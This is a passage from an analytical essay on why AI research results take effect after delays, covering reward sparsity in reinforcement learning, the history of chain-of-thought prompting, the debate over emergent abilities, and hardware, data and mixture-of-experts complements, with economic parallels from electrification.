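With 10,000 problems, the model would earn a reward on about 620 of them at a success rate of p = 0.001 per attempt, compared with about 9,600 at p = 0.05. The weaker model can still learn, but much more slowly. The developer could also pay for more attempts. A 50% chance of at least one reward on a problem takes 14 attempts at p = 0.05 and 693 at p = 0.001, which is expensive but possible. At one success in a million, it takes about 693,000 attempts per problem, so in practice the method doesn't work.

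Developers can partly get around this by rewarding something easier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with tools for proving programs correct. Before training, the model's average reward on validation problems was only 0.022. The reward scheme gave partial credit to programs that built successfully but failed verification, and the model's rewards rose quickly. That rise alone doesn't show that the model got better at writing verified programs, because unverified programs could also earn credit.

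### Chain-of-thought prompting

The best-documented method of this kind involves no training at all. The usual way to prompt a language model was to show it a few questions with their answers and then ask a new question. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the intermediate reasoning to each example, so that the model would write out its own reasoning before answering. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used them on several families of models. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems:

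| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answer only (%) | With reasoning steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse with the method than without it. They wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often failed to reach an answer that the team could extract. But the largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous best score of 55%, which came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model checking its answers.

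The PaLM scores also give a rough compute-equivalent gain. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the training compute as 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for the 62-billion-parameter model and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the largest, a ratio of 8.6. The smaller model with reasoning steps easily beat the larger one without them, so the gain on this test was more than 8.6. At 8 billion parameters, the gain was less than 1.

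The chain-of-thought team tested whether the larger models benefited only from having more text in which to compute. They had the largest LaMDA model print a row of dots before answering, and separately had it give its reasoning after the answer. It scored 6.4% with the dots and 6.1% with the reasoning after the answer, about the same as with no reasoning. To do better, the model apparently had to write useful steps and then use them, which is impossible for a model that can't write useful steps.

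The team put the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting at around 100 billion parameters, but it depends on the task. When the task was to join the last letters of two words, reasoning steps raised even the smallest PaLM model's accuracy from under 3% to over 18%. In an earlier experiment listed in the survey of emergent abilities, researchers fine-tuned models to write out intermediate steps for eight-digit addition. This began to help at 40 million parameters, with about 1,500 times less training compute than the survey lists for chain-of-thought prompting on word problems.

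### Did hobbyists find it first?

Several writers say that hobbyists were prompting models to work step by step long before academics published on it. *NN Inner Monologue*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. GPT-3 usually got simple multiplication wrong, but these users found it could often succeed if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

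The essay is a retrospective account and gives no scores for these early attempts. A forum post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, records one experiment in detail. Its author used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to describe a two-step way of summing a list, then ran one copy of the model to pick out the next number and another to keep a running total. This worked after some mistakes and retries, but a person did much of the decomposition, a point one commenter raised in general terms. Another commenter tried similar prompts and got much poorer results. The post is good evidence that hobbyists were trying the idea, but weak evidence that it worked reliably.

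Two dated papers provide firmer evidence that the method predates the chain-of-thought paper. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* appeared in February 2021, 11 months before that paper, and describes ways to make GPT-3 break a problem into components before giving a verdict. A November 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, includes a sample prompt telling the model to solve a problem by splitting it into steps. Hobbyists therefore seem to have found the method first, although the exact month is known only from their own accounts. The 2022 chain-of-thought paper added systematic measurements, which showed, among other things, that the method harms small models.

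The underlying idea is older still. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" cites 2017 work that trained models from scratch to write intermediate steps in ordinary language, which required a large and costly set of worked solutions.

Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, takes the 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper as a sign that tests before release can miss much of what a model can do. The 46.9% in the table overstates what people had missed, though, because it comes from a later version of GPT-3, which had presumably been trained further to follow instructions. It doesn't show how well the 2020 model would have done.

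It's also unclear how much the idea's slow spread mattered. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay urging safety researchers not to advance capabilities, claims that step-by-step prompting took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that this drastically slowed progress. A commenter asked what the evidence was for "drastically". Only 18 months passed between July 2020 and the paper, and in 2020 few models were large enough to benefit. Publishing earlier would have helped developers who already had large enough models and might have encouraged others to build them, but it couldn't have made the method work on a model with 7 billion parameters.

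### From prompts to reasoning models

Researchers soon began using models' own reasoning as training data. In *STaR* (March 2022), a model is given a few worked examples and then writes solutions to many problems. When it gets one wrong, it is given the correct answer and tries to write a justification. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the solutions that led to correct answers and repeat the process. According to the review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

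The first round of this loop works only if the model already does better than chance. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 couldn't get started even on arithmetic. STaR also reports trouble with yes-or-no questions, where a model often reaches the right answer by luck and then learns from bad reasoning. For such questions, the p in the formula must be the chance of a sound solution, which may be far below the chance of a correct answer.

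Two months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that the method didn't need worked examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer produced large gains across tests of arithmetic and logic. The survey of emergent abilities lists this version as working at the scale of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) brought large-scale reinforcement learning to this kind of reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that R1-Zero learned only from automatic rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without human-written reasoning. It reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that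 the model's text was hard to read and mixed languages. To train R1, the company started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

R1 came 34 months after STaR. Weak base models can explain only part of that delay. On much harder problems, models presumably succeeded too rarely to earn many rewards. But PaLM was already solving more than half of the GSM8K problems in early 2022, so a developer with a model of that quality would have had plenty of correct attempts to reward. The rest of the delay must have had other causes, perhaps the cost of generating so many attempts or a lack of interest in trying.

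Reinforcement learning eventually had a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. On those three, reasoning models jumped ahead when they appeared and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers also started spending more compute on answering each question at about the same time, so the gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. The three measures mainly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

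### New ability, or old ability more often?

Reinforcement learning might never teach a model to solve anything new if it can only reward what the model already does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy, but when k is in the hundreds, it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

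"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. With enough attempts per problem, the base models solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

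Training can have both effects. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other, so average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. Given 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, and the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether base models given hundreds of attempts were reasoning correctly or just guessing the right number. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. On a harder competition test, it did so for 5 out of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. They also found that base models assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning the trained models wrote. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a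 stronger one, did add new reasoning patterns. So a small model that gains little from its own attempts may still improve once someone has built a stronger model for it to learn from.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, from February 2026, argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities because the model practises simple sub-tasks it can already sometimes solve, then combines them into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts. Even with 1,024 attempts, it has only a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time, an ability that 1,024 attempts before training would almost certainly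 have missed.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow before calling an ability absent. Yue and colleagues concede that random text would eventually contain a correct solution, but defend their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts as practical. The disagreement also depends on the training method. Yue and colleagues studied particular public recipes from 2025 and suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims to exceed the base model's abilities with a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones.

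Researchers disagree about whether further training mainly makes a model use its existing abilities more often or can also build new ones, but both sides agree that the base model matters. If the first view is right, a published training method can do little until pre-training supplies the ability. If the second is right, the base model needs only the component skills, so the method can work sooner.

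### Are the jumps real?

The tables above seem to show abilities appearing only at a certain size. In their survey, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They also applied the term to methods that are useless or harmful until the model is large enough. They listed dozens of cases. In one, GPT-3 scored near zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion parameters, at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

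Even experts can misjudge the cause of such a failure. Given a single example, the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with about eight times as much training compute and no major change in design.

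If abilities emerge and methods start working unpredictably as models grow, a failed test on a small model is weak evidence about when a method will work, or whether it ever will. The model size a method needs can also change. In one experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, but another team soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design. Improving a method can therefore make it useful before larger models are available.

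In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) puts their argument in terms of a nonlinear measure such as x<sup>n</sup>. Take a task with ten steps that gives no credit unless all of them are right. If a model gets each step right with probability s, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it succeeds with probability s<sup>10</sup>:

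| Accuracy per step | Success on the ten-step task | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 84% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 59.9% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 90.4% | nearly 100% |

Accuracy per step can rise smoothly while success on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team plotted results with continuous measures, most of the jumps disappeared. The team acknowledged that some might be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

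The last column applies this argument to reinforcement learning. A model with 70% accuracy per step fails the task 97% of the time and looks nearly useless on a benchmark, yet most groups of 64 attempts contain at least one success to reward. A training method can therefore start working while the model's benchmark score is still very low.

On this view the wait is just as long, but researchers can predict roughly when it will end. Suppose that errors per step halve with every tenfold increase in training compute, and that a model currently gets 60% of steps right. On a test of 100 ten-step problems, it will probably solve one or none. After two tenfold increases it will get 90% of steps right and solve about 35 of the problems. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year, that takes 3.3 years. Researchers who measured accuracy per step could have made a reasonable forecast at the start, even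 though the final answers alone would have suggested that the method didn't work. The jump is real for users either way, because one wrong step in ten still makes the whole calculation wrong.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that on six tasks with apparent jumps, the error in predicting the correct text was already falling in small models whose scores hadn't yet improved. But they called all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get wrong. They also couldn't tell from the smooth curves at what scale a score would jump.

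*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two multiple-choice exams to test the claim that jumps in ability come from scoring. The researchers followed models through pre-training and tracked accuracy along with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and a score for the error in its predicted probabilities. All three measures stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that jumps come only from scoring, but it doesn't contradict the smooth curves that other researchers found on other tasks and measures.

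*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts a proposal to define emergence by pre-training error instead of model size. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher error lack it and models with lower error have it. A method that depends on the ability therefore works only once a model's error is low enough, which developers can achieve sooner with better data or algorithms as well as more compute. If continuous measures of the ability stay flat above that error threshold, developers have no warning before the first model crosses it. After that, other developers can estimate when their own models will reach the same error, provided they measure it on the same text.

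## Results that wait for hardware, data or another invention

A published method may need complements besides a capable base model, such as faster chips, a larger dataset or a second invention. Until a complement arrives, the method has a smaller effect on capabilities if the complement is partial, and no effect if it is strict.

### The last complement to arrive

When a method has several strict complements, the slowest one sets the earliest date for a capability effect. Let T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on be the times from publication until each complement becomes available. The delay until the method could first have an effect is

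T = max(T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub>)

Suppose an invented method has three strict complements that arrive independently, and the wait for each is exponentially distributed with an average of 2 years. An exponential wait is one in which the event is equally likely to happen at any moment, however long people have already waited. With three complements outstanding, arrivals are three times as frequent as with one, so the first comes after 2/3 of a year on average. The next takes another year, and the last takes another 2 years. The expected delay is therefore

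E[T] = 2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 3.7 years

If a method needs three complements that arrive independently at a constant rate, each after two years on average, the average wait for all three is 3.7 years. The method has a 14% chance of waiting more than six years, compared with 5% for a method that needs only one complement. For an average of 2 of the 3.7 years, only one complement is missing, yet the method still looks as useless as it did when it was published. Supplying one of the three immediately would only reduce the average wait to 3 years.

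Partial complements produce a more gradual effect. Suppose that each of the three doubles the method's gain by itself:

| Complements in place | Average time after publication | Gain if all are strict | Gain if all are partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | none | 2 |
| 2 | 1.7 years | none | 4 |
| 3 | 3.7 years | 8 | 8 |

The full gain arrives on the same date either way, but with partial complements somebody could notice a twofold gain within a year.

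The calculation also assumes that the three complements arrive independently. If one event, such as the release of a cheap new processor, makes all three available at once, the expected delay is 2 years. If such an event has a 50% chance of happening and the complements otherwise arrive independently, the expected delay is 2.8 years. Complements that require the same engineers or money tend to arrive further apart, which lengthens the wait. If nobody starts work on a complement until the previous one is finished, the expected delay is 6 years.

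### What economists learned from the electric motor

Economists have studied complements most closely in the history of electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) points out that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. David was trying to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

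Factories were slow to adopt electric power partly because generating it was inefficient at first. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe how utilities made generation much more efficient between 1910 and 1920 by building large central power plants and connecting them over wider areas. Electricity prices fell substantially in real terms, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

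Part of the gain from electricity depended on how firms used it. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built multi-storey factories around the engine. Many owners kept this layout when they added electric motors, because replacing a plant that still worked was unprofitable. Larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and built single-storey factories laid out so that materials could move through them quickly. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) argues that the extra output from the same capital and labour mattered more than the energy saved. After about three decades of growth below 1% a year, American manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

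Only the power-plant part of this history has a direct counterpart in AI capabilities. Cheaper electricity resembles a fall in the cost of running a model. A redesigned factory resembles an insurance company that has reorganised its claims department around a language model. The reorganisation may take ten years, but that is a delay in using the model, which could already read the claims at the start.

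Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's theory of general purpose technologies applies to both capability and adoption. These technologies, such as steam power and microelectronics, have many uses and much room for improvement. In a passage that David and Wright quote, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that an advance in such a technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. The theory applies to capability when an AI laboratory uses better microchips, which make its research on algorithms more productive. It applies to adoption when a bank uses AI.

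Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* presents a formal model in which each new general purpose technology speeds up growth only after enough compatible inputs exist. Until then, output grows slowly or even falls while people invest in those inputs.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in a working paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that firms adopting a new technology must make large and often unmeasured investments and rethink how they organise production (quoted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies*, 2019). If a firm spends a year retraining its staff, national statistics record the wages but not the skills, so productivity appears to fall before it rises. This apparent fall is not evidence that AI systems have failed to improve.

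David and Wright attribute the 1920s surge in productivity from electrification partly to labour market changes that had separate causes. Mass immigration had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a reason to reorganise work. So even with 40 years of records, it is hard to identify one complement that determined when the surge came.

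### Backpropagation, graphics processors and ImageNet

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for training neural networks. After the network makes a prediction, the procedure measures the error at the output and works backward through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication of large matrices.

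*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and lists reinventions in 1976 and 1988. In 1982, researchers described deep convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors across a whole image. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989. AlexNet, the image classifier whose success drew the field's attention to these methods, came in 2012, 23 years after LeCun's network and 49 years after Hooker's date for the invention of backpropagation.

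Hooker blames the gap largely on hardware. Ordinary processors of the time handled instructions one at a time and fetched data through a single channel to memory, so large matrix multiplications were very slow. Graphics processors (GPUs), which chip companies had developed for video games and films, carry out many simple operations in parallel. Researchers began using them to train neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

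The Google result also shows that GPUs weren't strictly necessary by then, since a rich company could manage without them. In 1989 the lack of parallel hardware was probably much closer to a strict limit for large networks, because nobody could buy the equivalent of 16,000 modern cores. Smaller networks could already learn, as LeCun's shows.

Large networks also needed many labelled examples, or they would mostly memorise the few they had. ImageNet, a collection of about 1.5 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, became available in 2010, according to Alexander Wissner-Gross's Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*. AlexNet followed in 2012. Researchers were already trying neural networks on GPUs by 2004, so the dataset seems to have been the last requirement to be met. This order is uncertain because GPUs improved every year, with no particular date when they became fast enough to train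 on a million photographs.

*Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a series of essays from the early 1980s, argued from biological evidence that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. Engineers tried to build it, but the Connection Machine of 1985, a highly parallel computer, was better suited to the logic programming that then dominated AI. Later chips designed for neural networks looked promising, but each revision required expensive custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to pay for it. An observer in 1985 could have known that neural networks needed parallel hardware, but had no way to predict that the video game market would fund its development.

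Hooker gives no comparable example of anyone calling early on for a huge set of labelled images, and data plays almost no part in her explanation of the delay. She does say that neural network researchers had to write low-level code while their colleagues in symbolic AI had convenient languages, and that better tools emerged only in the 2000s. Software was a partial complement, since the lack of good tools slowed experiments but didn't prevent them.

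### Mixture of experts after 1991

The mixture of experts needed a different combination of complements. The long delay applies to its sparse form, which makes a network much larger without making it much slower. In the original designs, each expert was an entire network, and combining them was similar to averaging the predictions of several models, according to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022). Those designs didn't need thousands of linked chips, and Wissner-Gross credits a variant of them with helping IBM's Watson win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

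In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013), Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever put several mixtures of experts inside one network and tested it on handwritten digits and speech sounds. They hoped such models would lead to larger networks that still needed little computation. But their gate blended the outputs of all the experts, so every expert had to run on every input and the design saved no computation. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few experts with the highest gate values, which saved computation but created several engineering problems.

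One was load balancing. The gate tends to send most inputs to the same few experts. Those experts then train faster, so the gate favours them even more. The team added up each expert's gate values over a batch of examples, called the total its importance, and penalised the model by

L = w · CV<sup>2</sup>

where CV is the standard deviation of the experts' importance divided by the mean, and w sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts of importance 25 each, CV<sup>2</sup> is 0. With values of 70, 10, 10 and 10, it is 1.08. Equal importance still allows one expert to receive many examples with small weights while another receives a few with large ones, so the team added a second penalty to even out the number of examples.

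Sparse gating also leaves each expert with small batches, which GPUs process inefficiently. If the gate chooses k of n experts for each of b examples, each expert gets only about kb/n examples at a time. With 4 of 256 experts and a batch of 1,024, each expert gets about 16. The team spread the model over many processors but kept only one copy of each expert, which received examples from every processor's batch. With 32 processors, each with a batch of 1,024, each expert gets about 512 examples.

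Slow links between chips were also an obstacle. Inputs have to travel to whichever processor holds the chosen expert, and a group of GPUs could do arithmetic thousands of times faster than it could move data between chips. Shazeer's team partly made up for the lack of a faster network by redesigning the experts to do more computation on the data they received. For an expert with one hidden layer, the ratio of computation to data moved equals the number of units in that layer, so the team used layers with thousands of units.

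Networks that switch parts of themselves on and off also needed larger datasets. Earlier experiments with them had used at most 600,000 images, too few to train billions of parameters. The 2017 language experiments used about 829 million words of news.

Researchers identified most of these obstacles only in the 2010s. Eigen's team reported the load-balancing problem in 2013 and handled it with a hard constraint early in training. In many papers before 2017, researchers recognised that GPUs were bad at branching and suggested switching whole blocks of a network on or off. Shazeer and colleagues listed the obstacles together, but in the paper that announced their solution. A team in that position has some reason to present earlier failures as an orderly set of problems it has just solved, so the list is weaker evidence than one from 2013 would have been.

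Even then, Fedus and colleagues describe follow-up work as fairly dormant until 2020, because researchers were concentrating on the Transformer. The 2017 model had placed its experts between LSTM layers. GShard (2020) and Switch Transformers (2021) replaced layers inside a Transformer with experts. The Transformer was therefore part of what the 2017 result needed, but it was already public that year, so its invention can't explain the later wait. The remaining delay was in combining the two designs and building software that could spread experts efficiently over many chips.

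A Switch model with 1.6 trillion parameters learned four times faster in pre-training but did poorly when fine-tuned on tasks that required reasoning. Later designs used fewer, larger experts. One of them, Google's GLaM, beat GPT-3 when given one example or none, and it used 49% fewer operations per token.

Forecasts about very large models conflicted. Sanderson and colleagues think that the design gives its largest gains above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, where developers have enough hardware to exploit the extra parameters. In 2022, however, Aidan Clark and colleagues found that the gains shrank as models grew, and they extrapolated that the gains would vanish at about 900 billion parameters. All their models had trained on the same 130 billion word fragments, and Fedus and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis with more text. A reader who trusted the extrapolation would have expected frontier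 developers to abandon the design, but Google was using it in Gemini by 2025.

### Does hardware decide which ideas win?

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. This implies that a good idea may have to wait for suitable hardware, and that the winning idea may not be the best one. The history of backpropagation supports the first claim quite well, since the procedure changed little and its results improved greatly once researchers could run it on GPUs.

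The claim about merit is much harder to test. One of Hooker's examples is the capsule network, a 2017 computer vision design meant to handle rotated objects better. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other chips built for matrix multiplication. This shows that the idea was harder for researchers to try. No one knows whether capsule networks would have beaten conventional ones on hardware that suited them, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly suggests that text diffusion, an alternative to the usual way of generating text, might prove better in the long run.

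The historical cases are also a biased sample. Backpropagation is among them because it eventually worked. Ideas that still lack suitable hardware look the same as ideas that were never any good, so nobody can count them and calculate how often hardware is the reason for failure.

Sparse networks are a somewhat better comparison because they include methods with a similar aim. Deleting individual parameters scattered throughout a network reduces the arithmetic required, but often doesn't save time on chips that work on regular blocks of memory. A mixture of experts skips entire blocks, so it does save time. Fedus and colleagues describe modern versions as designed together with the systems that run them. Hardware influenced which kind of sparsity succeeded, but partly because researchers adapted the idea to the machines they had, and "lottery" is a misleading word for that part of the process.

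If the wait is long enough, people can also reinvent a result without building on the original publication. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but could not get parts made with enough precision. The technology to build such a machine emerged only during the Second World War, and Hooker notes that engineers then rediscovered his main ideas without building on his work. If Babbage's design didn't help to cause the modern computer, the modern computer isn't a late effect of it. Backpropagation was also reinvented repeatedly, so it is similarly doubtful whether its delay should be measured from 1963.

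### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

Wissner-Gross argues that data has held AI back more than algorithms have. In his Edge essay he lists six well-known advances, along with the age of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time:

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
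| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He infers that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that key algorithms often go unused in the literature until somebody has the data they need. The last-to-arrive model would predict this if data usually came last.

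The six famous successes are a small, selective sample, with no large datasets that led to nothing and no advances that needed only a new algorithm. Wissner-Gross also dates algorithms and datasets inconsistently. He dates each algorithm from an early ancestor, since most of the systems used what he calls a variant, but he dates some datasets from their latest version. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before. Much of that text came from Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Dating the data from then would raise its age to ten years and the average age of the datasets to 4.2 years.

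Something that people replace often will look recent at the time of any breakthrough, whether or not it contributed. If a field gets a new standard dataset every five years and everyone uses the latest one, the dataset will be 2.5 years old on average when an advance occurs, which is almost exactly the figure Wissner-Gross found. The computers would look recent for the same reason, though he doesn't give their ages. For chess, hardware is a strong rival explanation because, according to Hooker, chess was one of the few tasks prestigious enough for companies to pay for specialised machines.

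Michael Witbrock, then a manager at IBM Research, gave a very different ranking. He credited processing power with about two-thirds of the advances over a decade, larger datasets with 20% and better algorithms with 10%, in a quotation on service-science.info's *AI Progress = Leaderboards + Compute + Data + Algorithms*. He offered this as an informal estimate, and because the three factors complement each other, there is no unique way to divide their joint gain. The estimate mainly shows that an informed person could look at much the same period and put hardware first.

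Wissner-Gross's data support a weaker conclusion, that a published algorithm can stay useful for decades and that a new dataset is a reason to try old algorithms again. ImageNet is the clearest case, although GPUs, which Wissner-Gross neglects, also contributed. Hooker discusses the same episode but neglects the data.

### Complements with a schedule and complements without one

Some of the things that research results wait for arrive on a fairly predictable schedule. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double regularly, and for decades it doubled roughly every two years. A researcher whose method needed 32 times as many transistors could therefore expect to wait about ten years. Individual chips can also be anticipated, because they take years to develop. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new generation typically took two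 to three years and $30 million to $80 million.

Unsolved research has no such schedule. Before 2013, nobody could have looked up when load balancing for sparse experts would work. Suppose a method needs a chip that is due in exactly 3 years and a research advance with an exponential wait averaging m years. The expected delay is

E[T] = 3 + m · e<sup>−3/m</sup>

Suppose a result can't take effect until two things exist: a chip due in 3 years and another invention, whose arrival time is exponentially distributed. If the mean wait for the invention is 2 years, the expected delay is 3.4 years, and there is a 78% chance that the chip arrives last and so determines the date. If the mean wait is 10 years, the expected delay is 10.4 years, and that chance falls to 26%. In the second case, even an accurate chip roadmap is little help in forecasting when the result will take effect.

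The wait for hardware or data can be as hard to predict as the wait for an invention. Hooker puts the lead time for chips made from new materials at 10 to 20 years, so developing them is itself a research project. Large labelled datasets often need no invention, only someone willing to pay for the labelling, so when they appear depends on a funding decision that could come at any time. GPU development did follow a roadmap, but it was the games industry's roadmap.

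Chip designers also favour methods that already work. According to Hooker, new hardware makes economic sense only if it will be used for more than three years, so designers concentrate on established models with known customers. A new method can then get stuck, because no one will build the chip it needs to prove its value until that value is proven. Neural networks avoided this problem because they could run on hardware that gamers had already paid for.

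*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for expected hardware before it is widely available, partly to create a market for it. A result published this way may take a long time to have an effect, but the researchers know what hardware it needs, though they may not know when that hardware will arrive. In 2020, Hooker thought it reasonable to predict that the next few generations of chips or specialised software would support networks with scattered missing parameters, and some early designs were already on sale. Two years later, Fedus and colleagues reported that hardware often still didn't support them efficiently. Two years is only about one chip generation, so this didn't refute the forecast. Meanwhile, developers who wanted sparsity could use mixtures of experts, which ran well on existing chips.

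## Results that matter only when combined with unrelated work

Large mixtures of experts were delayed partly because nobody had yet put them inside a Transformer, although both designs were public by 2017. This kind of delay ends when someone combines the two parts. It differs from waiting for a complement because both parts may already exist.

A single result can go through both kinds of delay. Suppose methods A and B from the earlier example, published in 2016 and 2022, were not combined until 2026. Until 2022, A had no complement. For the next four years, no system improved, although anyone who tried the two methods together would have found the gain. A group looking for it would have had to pick this pair out of all the others.

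### More combinations than anyone can test

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) presents a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural station crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. A successful combination becomes an idea that people can combine again. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. One more idea adds 100 pairs, one with each existing idea.

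| Ideas | Pairs | Pairs added by one more idea | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 | 166,167,000 |

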